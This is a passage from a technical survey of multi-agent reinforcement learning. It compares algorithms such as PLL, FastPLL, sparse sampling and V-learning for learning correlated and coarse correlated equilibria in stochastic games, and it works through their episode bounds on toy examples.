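On such a tree, the algorithm in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* finds a standard EFCE in about XA²/ε² episodes under bandit feedback, where X is the number of information sets of the player who has the most. Under Brown's definition, a player keeps receiving recommendations however often they disobey, and the number of episodes becomes about XA^(H+1)/ε². Each extra step under this definition therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about SA², whereas it multiplies PLL's exponential factor by at most S + 1.

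For small games, however, the tree's bound is far smaller than PLL's. In the toy game, the second formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁵ episodes, while PLL's bound gives 5 × 10¹⁹ for the same accuracy, ignoring constants and lower-order factors. By the same rough calculation, PLL's bound becomes smaller only at about 50 to 60 steps. Brown's objection to the size of the tree is a good one when players have many actions or limited memory, but it is a weaker argument for PLL in a short game with few actions, because PLL's bound is also exponential.

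### Sparse sampling

A game may also have too many states to visit even once. The second algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, SparseGame, is meant for this case. It needs a simulator, and it plans only for the state the players are in:

1. For every joint action, draw n possible next states from the simulator.
2. Run the same procedure on each of them, with one step fewer to go.
3. Average the resulting values and add the immediate rewards, which gives a one-shot game at the current state.
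4. Choose a Nash equilibrium of this game, and return its strategies and values.

The sample size n controls the width of the tree of possible futures. It must be of order H³/ε², up to logarithms and a smaller term, however many states the game has. The number of states doesn't matter because the average over the n sampled states only has to be close to the true expectation, and it can be close without the sample including every state.

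The paper gives the size of the tree as n to the power of the horizon. But the procedure draws n states for each joint action, so each node has A²n branches with two players and A^m·n with m players. The number of simulator calls therefore grows exponentially with the number of players as well as with H. In the two-player toy game, a tree with three levels and 10,800 branches per node takes about 10¹² simulator calls, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the players must plan again at the next state. BILL computes a complete policy from about 4 × 10⁹ samples. Sparse sampling is worthwhile only if S is very large and the horizon is short.

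The sensitivity that makes PLL reset its estimates also affects SparseGame. Kearns and colleagues warn that small differences in sampling can make the computed one-shot games unstable, so two players who run the algorithm separately may choose strategies from different equilibria. To avoid this mismatch, both players must follow the same run.

An algorithm whose running time does not depend on S must, without further assumptions, take time exponential in the horizon. Kearns, Mansour and Ng prove this for a single player in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm*. In a tree where every sequence of actions leads to a different state and only one of the A^H final outcomes gives a reward, the player has to search through the outcomes to find the reward. Such a tree has exponentially many states, so an algorithm polynomial in both S and H could still take exponential time on it. The lower bound therefore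 does not explain PLL's exponential dependence on H, which is present even when S is small.

### Slower learning at earlier steps

Another way to cope with shifting visits is to make the players change their early behaviour slowly. In the finite-horizon algorithm of *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, players never reset anything, but they learn more slowly at earlier steps. Over K episodes, the learning rate at step h is proportional to K to the power −(3(H−h)+1)/(3H+1). After each episode, every player sees the exact value of each of its actions at every pair.

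With four steps and K = 10¹³, the learning rates at steps 4, 3, 2 and 1 are proportional to 10⁻¹, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁰. The rates are smaller at earlier steps because a player's regret at a late step depends on how often a deviation would reach each history there. Those frequencies shift whenever any player changes their policy at an earlier step, and the learners at late steps must adapt before the frequencies have shifted far.

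The players reach an ε-CCE after about (C/ε)^(H+1/3) episodes, where C is polynomial in m, H and log A, and ε bounds the gain from deviating over the whole episode. This number does not depend on the number of states, but each extra step multiplies it by at least C/ε, so it grows faster with H when ε is smaller. In return, the equilibrium, unlike PLL's, is the uniform mixture of the policies that the players used, and it holds even against deviations that use memory.

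## Games with special structure: fast mixing, one controller, independent chains

Two features of general stochastic games make learning difficult. The states that players can reach depend on one another's behaviour, which changes as they learn, so PLL may have to discard its work at earlier steps. The other players' choices also change the transitions a learner faces, which makes it hard to achieve low regret against arbitrary opponents. In games that lack one of these features, simpler algorithms can avoid the exponential dependence on H.

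### Fast mixing

Brown calls a game γ-fast-mixing if the players reach every state-step pair with probability at least γ when they all act uniformly at random. In such a game the players don't need a simulator to sample a pair, because they can play at random until they reach it.

FastPLL uses random play to imitate BILL. It runs H epochs of L episodes each, one for every step, starting with step H. In the epoch for step h:

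- At steps before h, all players act uniformly at random.
- At step h, every player runs a swap-regret learner in each state. The payoff is the immediate reward plus the value estimate for the next state.
- At steps after h, the learners from earlier epochs carry on.

At the end of the epoch, each player permanently sets its estimate for each pair at step h to that pair's average payoff. The output has the same form as PLL's.

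Unlike PLL, FastPLL never has to unlock a pair, because the players move back to step h − 1 only when every state at step h has had enough visits. How often they visit those states depends on random play, not on anything they have learned. Later epochs change how often they visit a pair, but not the payoffs its learners receive, so the record stays valid. H epochs are therefore enough.

In the two-step game with Chicken, both players enter in a quarter of the episodes if they act at random. Under FastPLL, they learn how to play Chicken in the first epoch and decide whether to enter in the second. PLL could take five epochs on this game, or stop without locking Chicken. FastPLL gives the players a good record for Chicken even if they end up staying out, so its output, like BILL's, is close to an equilibrium from every pair and not just from the start.

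(Strictly, γ is zero in this game, because Brown requires every state to be possible at every step, including step 1. One can safely leave out the pairs that random play never reaches. Random play gives every joint action a positive probability, so no deviation reaches those pairs either.)

### The cost of FastPLL

For the error analysis to work, every pair needs

n = 128 BH⁴ log(10SHm/δ) / ε²

visits during its epoch, where B is the length of one run of a learner and is of order A³H² log A/ε². The errors then build up from step to step as in BILL, to at most 0.945εH.

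The epoch length in Brown's appendix is of order n/γ + log(2SH/δ)/γ². The first term is easy to explain, since a pair that the players reach with probability γ needs n/γ episodes on average to collect n visits. The second comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for fluctuations of order √L however rare the visits are. (The main text has a single term with γ^1.5, which is smaller than the appendix formula when γ is very small.)

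A multiplicative Chernoff bound removes the 1/γ² term. Let L = 2n/γ, so that each pair gets at least 2n visits on average. The chance that a given pair gets fewer than n is at most exp(−n/4), far below the δ/(2SH) that the proof allows. Over H epochs, the total is then about

A³H⁷ / (γε⁴)

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. If ε bounds the gain over the whole episode, this becomes A³H¹¹/(γε⁴).

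This is the estimate for BILL with 1/γ in place of S and whole episodes in place of single samples. The probabilities of the S states at any step add up to 1, so γ is at most 1/S and 1/γ is at least S. For the toy game with S = 3, A = 2, H = 4 and ε = 0.1, the best case is γ = 1/3, which gives about 4 × 10⁹ episodes. PLL's bound for the same game is 5 × 10¹⁹.

The players have to know γ to choose L. They could instead end each epoch once every pair at the current step has n visits. As in PLL, they would all agree on when to stop, but they would need to know which pairs can occur.

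### When random play is not enough

The bound is polynomial in 1/γ, but 1/γ can be exponential in H. In the combination lock, random play reaches the last state with probability 2^−(H−1), so FastPLL's bound doubles with every extra step. Golowich points out that random play reaches even the halfway state with probability only about 2^(−H/2).

PLL does better on this lock because its high initial estimates lead the player towards states it does not know. Suppose its learners choose evenly between actions that look equally good. At first the player nearly always falls into the dead end, so it locks the dead end at 0 for step H, then for step H − 1, and so on back to step 2. Now only the right actions look worthwhile, so the player reaches the last state and locks it. It then repeats the process for the state before, but the total is at most about H²/2 epochs. PLL's epochs are so long that it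 needs fewer episodes than FastPLL only on long locks. The threshold is about 70 steps if the player may lose at most half of the single reward, ignoring constants and logarithms.

With many players, γ can be tiny even in a two-step game. If ten players each choose whether to enter, and reach a state only when all of them do, random play reaches it about once in a thousand episodes. If each has ten actions and only one joint action leads to the state, random play needs ten billion episodes on average to reach it. Apart from its dependence on γ, FastPLL's bound grows only logarithmically with the number of players.

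A small γ doesn't always mean a game is hard. Suppose the players reach some state once in a million episodes, whatever they do. Then γ is at most 10⁻⁶, but a player can gain at most H/10⁶ on average by playing better there, so the players could ignore the state. The lock is hard because a good policy reaches the last state every time and random play almost never does. Fast mixing rules out that gap, and with it the problem of finding and revisiting important states. It doesn't stop opponents from changing the transitions, so FastPLL still works only if everyone uses it.

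### One player controls the state

In a single-controller game, every player's actions can affect the rewards, but only one player, the controller, affects the next state. The other players are called followers. For example, one firm's investments might determine a market's future capacity, while all the firms' prices affect today's profits.

*Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (2022) notes that a single-controller game is still non-stationary for any one player while the others change their strategies. But the change is milder than in a general game. The controller faces the same transitions in every episode, and only its rewards change. A follower cannot influence later steps, so it only needs to consider immediate rewards. The constructions that made low regret hard all relied on an opponent who changes the transitions, which no opponent can do to the controller here.

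To see why fixed transitions help so much, let the first player alone decide whether the players go to Chicken. It enters with probability p and, once there, dares with probability q. Staying out is worth 4 to it in total. If daring would earn u in some episode and giving way would earn w, the first player expects

pq·u + p(1 − q)·w + (1 − p)·4.

This contains products of p and q, but it is linear in x = pq and y = p(1 − q), the probabilities of reaching Chicken and then daring or giving way:

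x·u + y·w + (1 − x − y)·4.

The payoffs u and w depend on the second player and change from episode to episode, but the possible values of x and y are always those with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1. If the second player could block the entrance in some episodes, the same p and q would produce different x and y in different episodes.

The general form of x and y is an occupancy measure, which lists the probability of every combination of state, step and action. It has SHA entries, whereas there are A^(SH) deterministic policies. Its only constraints are linear and require the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. The controller therefore chooses a point from a fixed convex set in every episode and earns a reward linear in that point, a problem that online optimisation can solve efficiently.

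The controller still has to learn the transitions, and it sees only the rewards on its own path. Brown has it run Shifted Bandit UC-O-REPS (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019), which optimises over occupancy measures and keeps a confidence set for the transitions. *B²OMD* (2026) reports that the algorithm's regret grows as K^(3/4). In the notation used here, about H⁶S⁴A/ε⁴ episodes bring the average regret per episode below εH.

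Later algorithms need far fewer episodes. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) achieves regret of order √K, which reduces the number of episodes to about H²S²A/ε². Two papers from November 2026, *B²OMD* and *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, achieve the optimal regret of order √(H³SAK), up to logarithmic factors, which reduces the number to about HSA/ε². Brown's scheme uses the controller's algorithm as a black box, so it can use any of these algorithms whose guarantee holds when followers react to earlier play.

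### What the followers do

Each follower runs one swap-regret learner for every pair. Before an episode, each of its learners draws an action, which gives the follower a complete policy. After the episode, the learners for the pairs visited in that episode record the immediate rewards, and the others record a reward of 0.

Recording 0 at an unvisited pair is correct because every action there would have earned 0 in that episode. It also lets all learners advance by one round per episode, even though the controller keeps changing how often the players visit each state. A rarely visited state contributes little regret because nearly all its rounds earn 0.

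At any step, a follower's regret is the sum of the regrets of S learners, so each learner must reduce its average regret to about ε/S. This takes on the order of S²A³ log A/ε² episodes. The follower's total regret over the H steps is then at most εH per episode. Followers need no value estimates, so they have nothing to lock and can learn at all steps at the same time.

### Actual play converges

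Both guarantees hold whatever the other players do, so the one-shot theorem applies with whole policies as actions. The uniform mixture of the policies the players used is then an ε-CCE. By Brown's Theorem 7, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if every player restarts regularly. The controller and the followers may restart at different times, because neither guarantee depends on the others' learners. The total number of episodes is 8 log(m/δ)/ε² times the longer of the two restart intervals.

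PLL did not have this property, because a player could spend a whole epoch acting on an estimate that was far too high. The controller's algorithm evaluates policies by the rewards they actually produce. If entering Chicken keeps yielding less reward than staying out, the algorithm learns to stay out, and the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the history.

The total is about max(H⁶S⁴A/ε⁶, S²A³/ε⁴) episodes with the 2019 subroutine and about max(HSA, S²A³)/ε⁴ with the optimal one. In a single-controller version of the toy game, these totals are 7 × 10¹¹ and 7 × 10⁵ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the optimal subroutine, the followers' term is the larger one in the toy game. If ε bounds the gain over the whole episode, the total with the optimal subroutine becomes max(H⁵SA, H⁴S²A³)/ε⁴.

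The equilibrium is weaker than the one PLL produces. The followers have low swap regret, but the controller's algorithm bounds only ordinary regret, so the result is a CCE and not a correlated equilibrium. Brown's proof also covers only deviations to Markov policies, and a player who uses the history of play may gain more against such a mixture.

### One controller and stationary policies

Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, prove a hardness result for single-controller games that seems at first to contradict Brown's result. They study the problem of computing a stationary Markov CCE in discounted games, which go on forever but count later rewards for less. A stationary Markov CCE assigns each state one distribution over joint actions and draws from it afresh on every visit.

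Finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players, two actions each and a fixed discount factor. If the equilibrium condition has to hold from every state, the problem is hard even when players may gain up to some small constant by deviating. If it has to hold only from the initial distribution, hardness for a constant gain depends on an unproved conjecture, the PCP-for-PPAD hypothesis. Without the conjecture, Farina and colleagues prove hardness when the permitted gain shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

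The proof turns a circuit into a game with one state for every node. A node has the value 0 if the follower plays 1 in its state with probability at most 1/4, and the value 1 if that probability is at least 3/4. The follower earns 1 for matching the controller's action. In the simpler version of the game, the controller earns 1 whenever the follower plays 1, so states whose nodes have the value 1 are worth more to the controller.

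Suppose node v should be the negation of node u. In v's state, the controller can play 0 and move to u's state, or play 1 and move to a final state worth 1/2. With the discount factor used in the construction, u's state is worth at least 45/64 if u is 1, so the controller plays 0. If u is 0, u's state is worth at most 19/64, so the controller plays 1. In both cases the follower copies the controller, and v gets the right value. Other gates work in a similar way.

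The circuit may contain loops, in which case all its values must be consistent at once. A game with a last step cannot contain such loops, so backward induction still works.

Brown's scheme also produces a different kind of policy. To play its CCE, the players use a common random seed to choose a past episode and then follow that episode's policies throughout, which correlates their actions across states. Farina and colleagues point out that low-regret learning is efficient in their discounted games too, by the same argument about occupancy measures, and that it yields this kind of CCE. The problem becomes hard when the players must draw their actions afresh on every visit to a state from a fixed rule.

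### Each player moves its own state

In a game with independent chains, every player has its own local state, and only that player's actions affect it. The rewards can depend on everybody's states and actions. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) gives the example of households with solar panels and batteries. A household's consumption and the local weather determine how full its battery is the next day, while the price of electricity depends on total demand. The households have to be far enough apart for their weather to be independent.

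Independent chains remove the same difficulty as a single controller, but for every player, because opponents can change a player's rewards but not its transitions. Players also don't have to learn over the joint state space. A hundred households with ten battery levels each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, but each household only has to learn about its own ten.

In a game with episodes of H steps, the results for controllers already give a polynomial bound without any assumption about mixing. If the starting states are independent too, and each player's policy depends only on its own local state and the step, every player faces the controller's problem and can run the controller's algorithm. If that algorithm is optimal, each player's average regret per episode falls below ε after about H³SA/ε² episodes, where S is now the number of local states of one player. The mixture of the players' policies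 is then an ε-CCE against deviations that also depend only on the local state and the step.

Etesami studies a harder setting, in which play never restarts. Players care about their long-run average reward, and they observe only their own states, actions and payoffs. An earlier algorithm by Qin and Etesami (2024), in *Learning ϵ-Nash Equilibrium Stationary Policies in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, divided play into episodes in which everyone kept their policy fixed, and needed a signal to tell the players when an episode was over. It came with a guarantee of eventual convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium, under a stability assumption, but no rate. The new algorithm needs no episodes or signals. After every single step, each player does the following:

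1. It adds the observed transition to its counts. When the number of visits to a combination of local state and action reaches a power of two, it recalculates its confidence set for the transitions.
2. It estimates how much each combination pays. The one it has just used gets the observed reward divided by the share of time the player plans to spend on it, and all others get 0. The division makes up for how seldom the player observes each combination.
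3. It moves its occupancy measure slightly in the direction of higher payoffs, and then to the nearest point that is consistent with the confidence set. This determines its next policy.

The rule about powers of two keeps the set of allowed occupancy measures fixed for long stretches, so the set changes only about log T times for each combination over T steps. Between changes, policies move so slowly that the players' states stay close to the long-run distribution for their current policies, which makes the payoff estimates nearly correct on average. The players don't need a common clock, unlike in PLL, which gets reliable estimates by making everyone start and stop together.

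### What replaces the horizon

Without episodes there is no H, and two other quantities take its place. The first is the rate at which a player's chain becomes independent of its past. Etesami assumes that under any stationary policy, the difference between two distributions over a player's local states shrinks to at most 1 − μ times its size in every step. An action's effect therefore lasts about 1/μ steps, compared with at most H steps in an episode. The second is the cover time C, the expected number of steps a player needs to visit all its local states under the worst stationary policy.

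The theorem also requires each player to spend at least a share λ of its time on every combination of local state and action, so that it keeps exploring. Compared with any fixed stationary policy that meets this requirement, a player's average regret after T steps is of order 1/√T, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors. For small λ, the main part of the bound is

mS^(3/2)A^(1/2) / (μ²λ³√T).

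It grows only linearly with the number of players and depends only on local states. The mixture of the policies that the players used is then an approximate CCE. The comparison covers only policies that react to a player's current local state, not deviations that use memory.

The 1/√T rate holds for a fixed λ, but in an ε-CCE no player can gain more than ε by switching to any other policy, including one that explores less. Let λ₀ be the largest share that a player could guarantee for all combinations at once. Any policy can meet the requirement by exploring for a fraction λ/λ₀ of the time, which lowers its average reward by at most λ/λ₀. Setting λ = ελ₀/2 keeps this loss to at most ε/2. The number of steps needed to bring the bound below ε is then of order 1/ε⁸, which is still polynomial but much larger than the 1/ε² for a fixed λ.

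The cover time can also be exponential. Consider a version of the combination lock with ten local states. The right action leads to the next state with probability 0.9 and back to the start with probability 0.1, and the wrong action swaps these probabilities. The last state always leads back to the start. Every state leads to the start with probability at least 0.1, so μ is at least 0.1 and the chain mixes quickly. A player who always chooses the right action reaches the last state in 39% of attempts, but one who always chooses the wrong action must advance nine times in a row with probability 0.1 each time, which takes about 1.1 billion steps on average.

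Etesami's theorem applies only when T is at least 256S³AC⁴/λ⁴, which is more than 10⁴⁷ steps in this example. The exploration requirement rules out such bad policies once a player knows its transitions well, so the algorithm may do far better than its bound. But the guarantee is polynomial only in a quantity that can grow exponentially with the length of the lock, as 1/γ can in FastPLL.

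## V-learning: polynomial in the horizon for general games

With V-learning, players in a general stochastic game can learn an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of episodes polynomial in H, without a simulator, fast mixing or any special structure. As in PLL, each player sees only the states and its own actions and rewards, runs one learner at every state-step pair, and starts with every value estimate at its maximum. But V-learning makes a small adjustment to an estimate after every visit and never locks or resets anything.

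Bai, Jin and Yu introduced V-learning for two-player zero-sum games in 2020. In October 2021 three groups independently extended it to general games: Jin and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Mao and Başar. The version below is by Jin and colleagues and has the best bounds of the three.

### The algorithm

For each pair (s, h), a player keeps a running estimate Ṽ(s, h), a capped estimate V(s, h), a visit counter n and a bandit learner. Both estimates start at H − h + 1, the counter starts at zero, and the learner starts by choosing every action with equal probability. On reaching (s, h), the player does the following:

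1. Draw an action from the learner's current distribution, receive the reward r and move to s′.
2. Add 1 to n.
3. Update the running estimate:
   Ṽ(s, h) ← (1 − αₙ) Ṽ(s, h) + αₙ [ r + V(s′, h+1) + βₙ ].
4. Set V(s, h) to Ṽ(s, h) or H − h + 1, whichever is smaller.
5. Give the learner the loss (H − r − V(s′, h+1)) / H for the action it took.

The learning rate is αₙ = (H+1)/(H+n). The exploration bonus is βₙ = c√(H³A/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where c is a constant. The bonus keeps estimates high at pairs with few visits and shrinks as visits accumulate.

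V-learning is named in contrast to Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every action. With several players, Q-learning would need an estimate for every joint action, and a player who can't see the others' actions couldn't update those estimates. V-learning needs one value per state-step pair and leaves the choice of action to the bandit learner.

Any bandit algorithm works if its regret is low with high probability, even when an adversary picks the losses. Jin and colleagues use follow-the-regularised-leader, which gives an action less probability the larger its estimated total loss. Since the player sees only the loss of the action it took, the algorithm estimates that action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the action's probability plus a small number γ, and it records 0 for the other actions. Adding γ makes the otherwise unbiased estimates slightly too low on average,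 but it keeps them from becoming enormous when an action's probability is tiny, so the regret bound holds in nearly every run. Brown assumed only a bound on expected regret, so PLL had to restart its learners and average over many runs.

### Old data fade quickly

After n visits, the running estimate is a weighted average of the n payoffs (each with its bonus). The first visit erases the starting value because α₁ = 1. From then on, the weight αₙⁱ of visit i among n visits is proportional to

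i(i+1)(i+2)…(i+H−1).

For H = 10, visit 200 has about 830 times the weight of visit 100. When n is large, the earlier half of the visits has about 1/2,000 of the total weight, and the most recent tenth has 69%.

In the two-step game with Chicken, suppose the players visit the starting pair 100,000 times while they value Chicken at 7, and their estimate then falls to 5. Under PLL they would discard everything they had learned at the starting pair, whereas under V-learning they continue from what they have learned. With H = 2, the payoffs based on the old estimate have 1/8 of the total weight once the pair has been visited 200,000 times, and 1/64 once it has been visited 400,000 times.

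The learning rate has to balance two dangers. If it were constant, the estimate would follow changes well but would never settle, because the latest few payoffs would always dominate it. If it were 1/n, the estimate would be a plain average and would settle, but early mistakes would stay in it for too long. To measure this, add up the weight that one payoff has in all later estimates at its pair. For V-learning, the sum is

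αᵢⁱ + αᵢ₊₁ⁱ + αᵢ₊₂ⁱ + … = 1 + 1/H.

With plain averages, the sum is 1/i + 1/(i+1) + …, which grows like the logarithm of the number of visits. For an early payoff, the sum is about 14 after a million visits.

This sum limits how much an error can grow as it moves back through the game. An error in the estimate for step h + 1 enters a payoff at step h, and through that payoff it affects all later estimates there. Its total effect grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H per step, and so over H steps by at most

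(1 + 1/H)^H < e ≈ 2.718.

For H = 10, the factor is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59. With plain averages, the same argument would give a factor of about 14 per step, or about 3 × 10¹¹ over ten steps. In PLL, with ten states and ten steps, a single lock at step 10 resets 90 pairs, and the locking rules allow up to about 11 billion epochs.

### Replaying the past

Slow forgetting alone would not remove the need for resets. The players' behaviour at later steps can still change abruptly, as when the first player's estimate for Chicken falls from 4.1 to 3.9, and estimates at earlier steps are then out of date. V-learning avoids this problem by choosing an output policy for which the old estimates are still correct.

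PLL produces one final record for each pair, so every estimate has to match the final records at later steps. In V-learning, the players instead replay the policies of particular past episodes:

1. Draw an episode k uniformly from 1 to K.
2. On reaching state s at step h, count the visits to (s, h) before episode k. If there were n, draw one of them, choosing visit i with probability αₙⁱ. Let k now stand for the episode of that visit.
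3. Each player draws an action from the distribution its learner used at (s, h) in episode k. Move on to the next step with the new k.

The index k always moves to an earlier episode. For example, if the players draw episode 800,000 at step 2, then at step 3 they choose among visits from before episode 800,000. They have to sample this way because when they updated their step 2 estimates in that episode, they used the step 3 estimate as it stood then, which was based on those same earlier visits.

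In symbols, let kᵢ be the episode of the i-th visit to (s, h), and let Wᵏ(s, h) be what a player expects from the replay if it reaches (s, h) with index k. Then

Wᵏ(s, h) = Σᵢ αₙⁱ E[ r + W^(kᵢ)(s′, h+1) ],

where the expectation is over the actions that the players' policies in episode kᵢ would draw. Apart from the bonus, the cap and sampling noise, the value estimates follow the same recursion. An estimate from episode k describes the replay from episode k, and nothing the players do later can make it wrong. They therefore never need to go back and correct it.

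The learning rate also determines how far back the index moves. When H = 10 and the players visit a pair at a steady rate, each draw reduces the index to 11/12 of its current value on average, so after ten draws it averages about 42% of its initial value. With plain averages, each draw would halve the index on average, leaving about 1/1,000 of its initial value after ten draws, so the players would be replaying their first attempts at the last steps.

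### Why nobody gains by deviating

The proof bounds each player's gain from deviating by the gap between two numbers. The upper number is the estimate V, which with high probability is at least what the player could earn with the best deviation from the replay. The lower number is at most what the player earns by obeying. It comes from the same recursion with the bonus subtracted instead of added, and it is needed only for the proof, so the players don't compute it.

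The upper bound follows by induction from the last step. Suppose it holds at step h + 1, and let a player reach (s, h) with index k. Before acting, the player doesn't know which visit i the replay will draw, so it has to choose one action against a weighted mixture of the others' past policies. The bandit learner faced the same sequence of policies and had low regret under the same weights, so the best single action would have received little more reward than the learner did. The bonus covers this difference and the sampling noise.

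After step h, the deviating player may be able to guess i from the others' actions and use the guess later. Jin and colleagues cover this case by assuming that the player learns the exact value of i after acting, which can only help it. By the induction hypothesis, the estimates from episode kᵢ still bound what the player can earn from step h + 1 on. The equilibrium therefore holds against deviations that use memory, even though the replay correlates the players' behaviour across steps.

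It remains to show that the gap is small on average. Let Δₕ be the sum over all K episodes of the gap at the state that the players visited at step h. The recursion gives

Δₕ ≤ HS + (1 + 1/H) Δₕ₊₁ + C√(H³SAK),

up to logarithmic factors, where C is a constant. The first term pays for first visits, when the player has no data at all. The last one adds up the bonuses. At a state with N visits, the bonuses √(H³A/n) sum to at most 2√(H³AN), and the total over S states is largest when the visits are spread evenly. Applying the recursion H times multiplies everything by at most e, so Δ₁ is of order H²S + √(H⁵SAK). The players start the replay from a uniformly drawn episode, which turns this sum into an average. Their gain from deviating is then about √(H⁵SA/K) for large K, and setting this equal to ε gives

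K of order H⁵SA/ε².

This argument also works when players stop visiting a state. If the first player stops entering Chicken because its estimate has fallen to 3.9, that estimate is still an upper bound on what it could earn there against the replay, so it loses little by staying out. Chicken then adds nothing more to the sum of the gaps, because only visited pairs count.

The bound for one player doesn't depend on how the other players learn, provided that each fixes a Markov policy before every episode and keeps a record of it. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems for arbitrary opponents, which concern what a player earns during learning compared with the best fixed policy in the same episodes. V-learning's guarantee concerns a replay that pairs policies from different episodes, and a player may do badly during learning even if it has no incentive to deviate from the replay. A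 later section explains why play during learning is much harder to control.

### What the players have to share

The players exchange no messages during learning. They must all draw the same episodes to carry out the replay, so they need a common random seed, which Jin and colleagues have someone broadcast once before play begins. All the players see the same states and have the same visit counts, so each can then work out the index alone.

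In Chicken, using separate seeds can give the drivers a reason to deviate. Suppose that only the first driver dared in half the recorded visits, and only the second dared in the other half. With a common seed, each of these outcomes occurs in half the episodes, and each driver gets 4.5 on average. Committing in advance to give way yields 4, and committing to dare yields 3.5, so neither driver gains by deviating. With separate seeds, both dare in a quarter of the episodes and both give way in another quarter. Each driver then averages 3.75 and would do better by always giving way, which yields 4.

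In a two-player zero-sum game, separate seeds are enough. Jin and colleagues show that the two independent replays form an approximate Nash equilibrium, again after about H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

A public seed gives players more information than the definitions of CCE and CE allow. In both definitions, a deviating player knows the history but not the seed, and in a CE it also knows its recommended action. Suppose the strategies of two learners in a matching game drift, and the second plays heads half the time overall but 90% of the time around episode 5,000. The first player can use the seed to tell when the replay has drawn episode 5,000. If it remembers what it earned around then, it can work out that the second will probably play heads. To match the definitions exactly, a mediator would have to collect the players' recorded policies, draw the episodes in private and send each player only an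 action.

The replay is also history-dependent. Suppose the players can reach state s at step 2 from either of two starting states, one of which came up only in the first hundred episodes. If they arrive from that state, they replay very early policies at s, whereas from the other they usually replay much later ones. A table with one entry per state-step pair can't represent this, so the players have to store the whole history of their learners, which Jin and colleagues put at HSK(A₁ + … + A_m) numbers. (Since an episode changes at most H of a player's SH distributions, storing only the changes would reduce this by roughly a factor of S.) With ten players and ten actions each, storing every player's distribution at one pair takes 100 numbers, while a single correlated distribution over joint actions takes ten billion. Finding an equilibrium in Markov policies for a general game requires a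 different approach, which a later section describes.

### The bounds, and what swap regret adds

The argument so far gives a CCE. For a CE, the learner needs low swap regret. Jin and colleagues adapt Blum and Mansour's construction, which runs one copy of follow-the-regularised-leader per action, to work with V-learning's weights and changing learning rate. The rest of the algorithm and the replay stay the same. The proof now compares the learner with a function that maps each recommended action to a replacement, rather than with the best single action.

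On a scale of 0 to 1, the weighted regret after n visits is of order √(HA/n) for the ordinary learner and A√(H/n) for the swap-regret learner. This makes the bonus larger by a factor of √A. The number of episodes grows with the square of the bonus, so the final bound gains a factor of A, while its dependence on H stays the same.

The three papers state the following bounds, where A is the largest number of actions any one player has and ε limits the gain over the whole episode. The bounds omit logarithmic factors, and the number of players m appears only in those factors.

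| Paper | Episodes for an ε-CCE | Episodes for an ε-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵SA/ε² | H⁵SA²/ε² |
| Song and colleagues | H⁵SA/ε² | H⁶SA²/ε² |
| Mao and Başar | H⁶SA/ε² | none given |

The bounds depend differently on H because the bandit learners differ. The weights concentrate on roughly the latest n/H visits, so a learner should change its policy faster when H is large. Jin and colleagues account for this in the learner's step size. Mao and Başar use online mirror descent, stabilised by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every update, but their step size doesn't depend on H. Under V-learning's weights, their learner's regret is of order H√(A/n), which requires a bonus of √(H⁴A/n) and adds a factor of H to the number of episodes. Song and colleagues have an extra factor of H only for the CE, which they attribute to a slightly different swap-regret algorithm.

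All three improve greatly on earlier work for games with many players. The best previous algorithm for general games was centralised and estimated the rewards and transitions for every joint action. According to Song and colleagues, it needs about H⁴S²(A₁A₂⋯A_m)/ε² episodes. Its power of H is slightly lower than V-learning's, but the product of the action counts makes it impractical for more than a few players.

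### Brown's exponential factor belongs to his scheme

PLL and V-learning solve nearly the same problem with the same information. V-learning's CE also passes Brown's test for an EFCE, since Brown's deviations f(a, s, h) are a special case of the deviations it guards against. To compare the two bounds, let ε limit the average gain per step, as Brown does:

| Algorithm | Episodes, up to logarithmic factors |
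|---|---|
| PLL | S⁶A³H¹³(S+1)^H/ε⁶ |
| V-learning for a CE | H³SA²/ε² |

For the toy game with S = 3, A = 2, H = 4 and ε = 0.1, V-learning's bound is about 77,000 episodes, while PLL's is 5 × 10¹⁹. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, V-learning's bound is 4 million episodes, while PLL's is about 9 × 10³⁵, even with the sharper count of its epochs.

So the factor (S+1)^H comes from Brown's method of locking and resetting estimates. Learning a correlated equilibrium doesn't require this factor, even with bandit feedback, no simulator and no communication during learning. PLL's output does have one advantage, because it draws recommendations independently at each pair from a single record, while V-learning's players have to replay a sequence of past episodes.

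These figures leave out constants, which are large for V-learning too. Jin and colleagues prove a regret bound with a constant of 10 for their ordinary learner. With H = 10, two actions and a logarithmic factor of 25, the bonus in the estimate must be at least about 2,200/√n. A player can earn at most 1 at step 10, so the estimate for a pair there stays at its maximum until about the five-millionth visit. A player who followed the proof exactly would need thousands of times more episodes than the simple formula gives. But the constants don't grow with H, so they don't affect the comparison for long horizons.

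### At least H³

No algorithm can learn an equilibrium of every game in fewer than about H³SA/ε² episodes. Mao and Başar derive this by giving all players but one a single action. The remaining player then faces a Markov decision process, and an ε-CCE is a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. Any lower bound for a single player therefore also applies to games.

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a full proof of the single-player bound. In its example, the player starts in a waiting state and decides when to leave. It then walks down a tree to one of about S leaves and chooses one of A actions there. Every combination of departure time, leaf and action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except for one, unknown to the player, that raises the chance of the good state slightly above 1/2. The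 good state gives a reward of 1 per step for a number of steps proportional to H, and the bad state gives none. Rewards start late enough that waiting doesn't reduce the total.

The three powers of H have two sources:

- The player has on the order of HSA combinations to test, because the departure time adds a factor of H. An episode tests only one of them.
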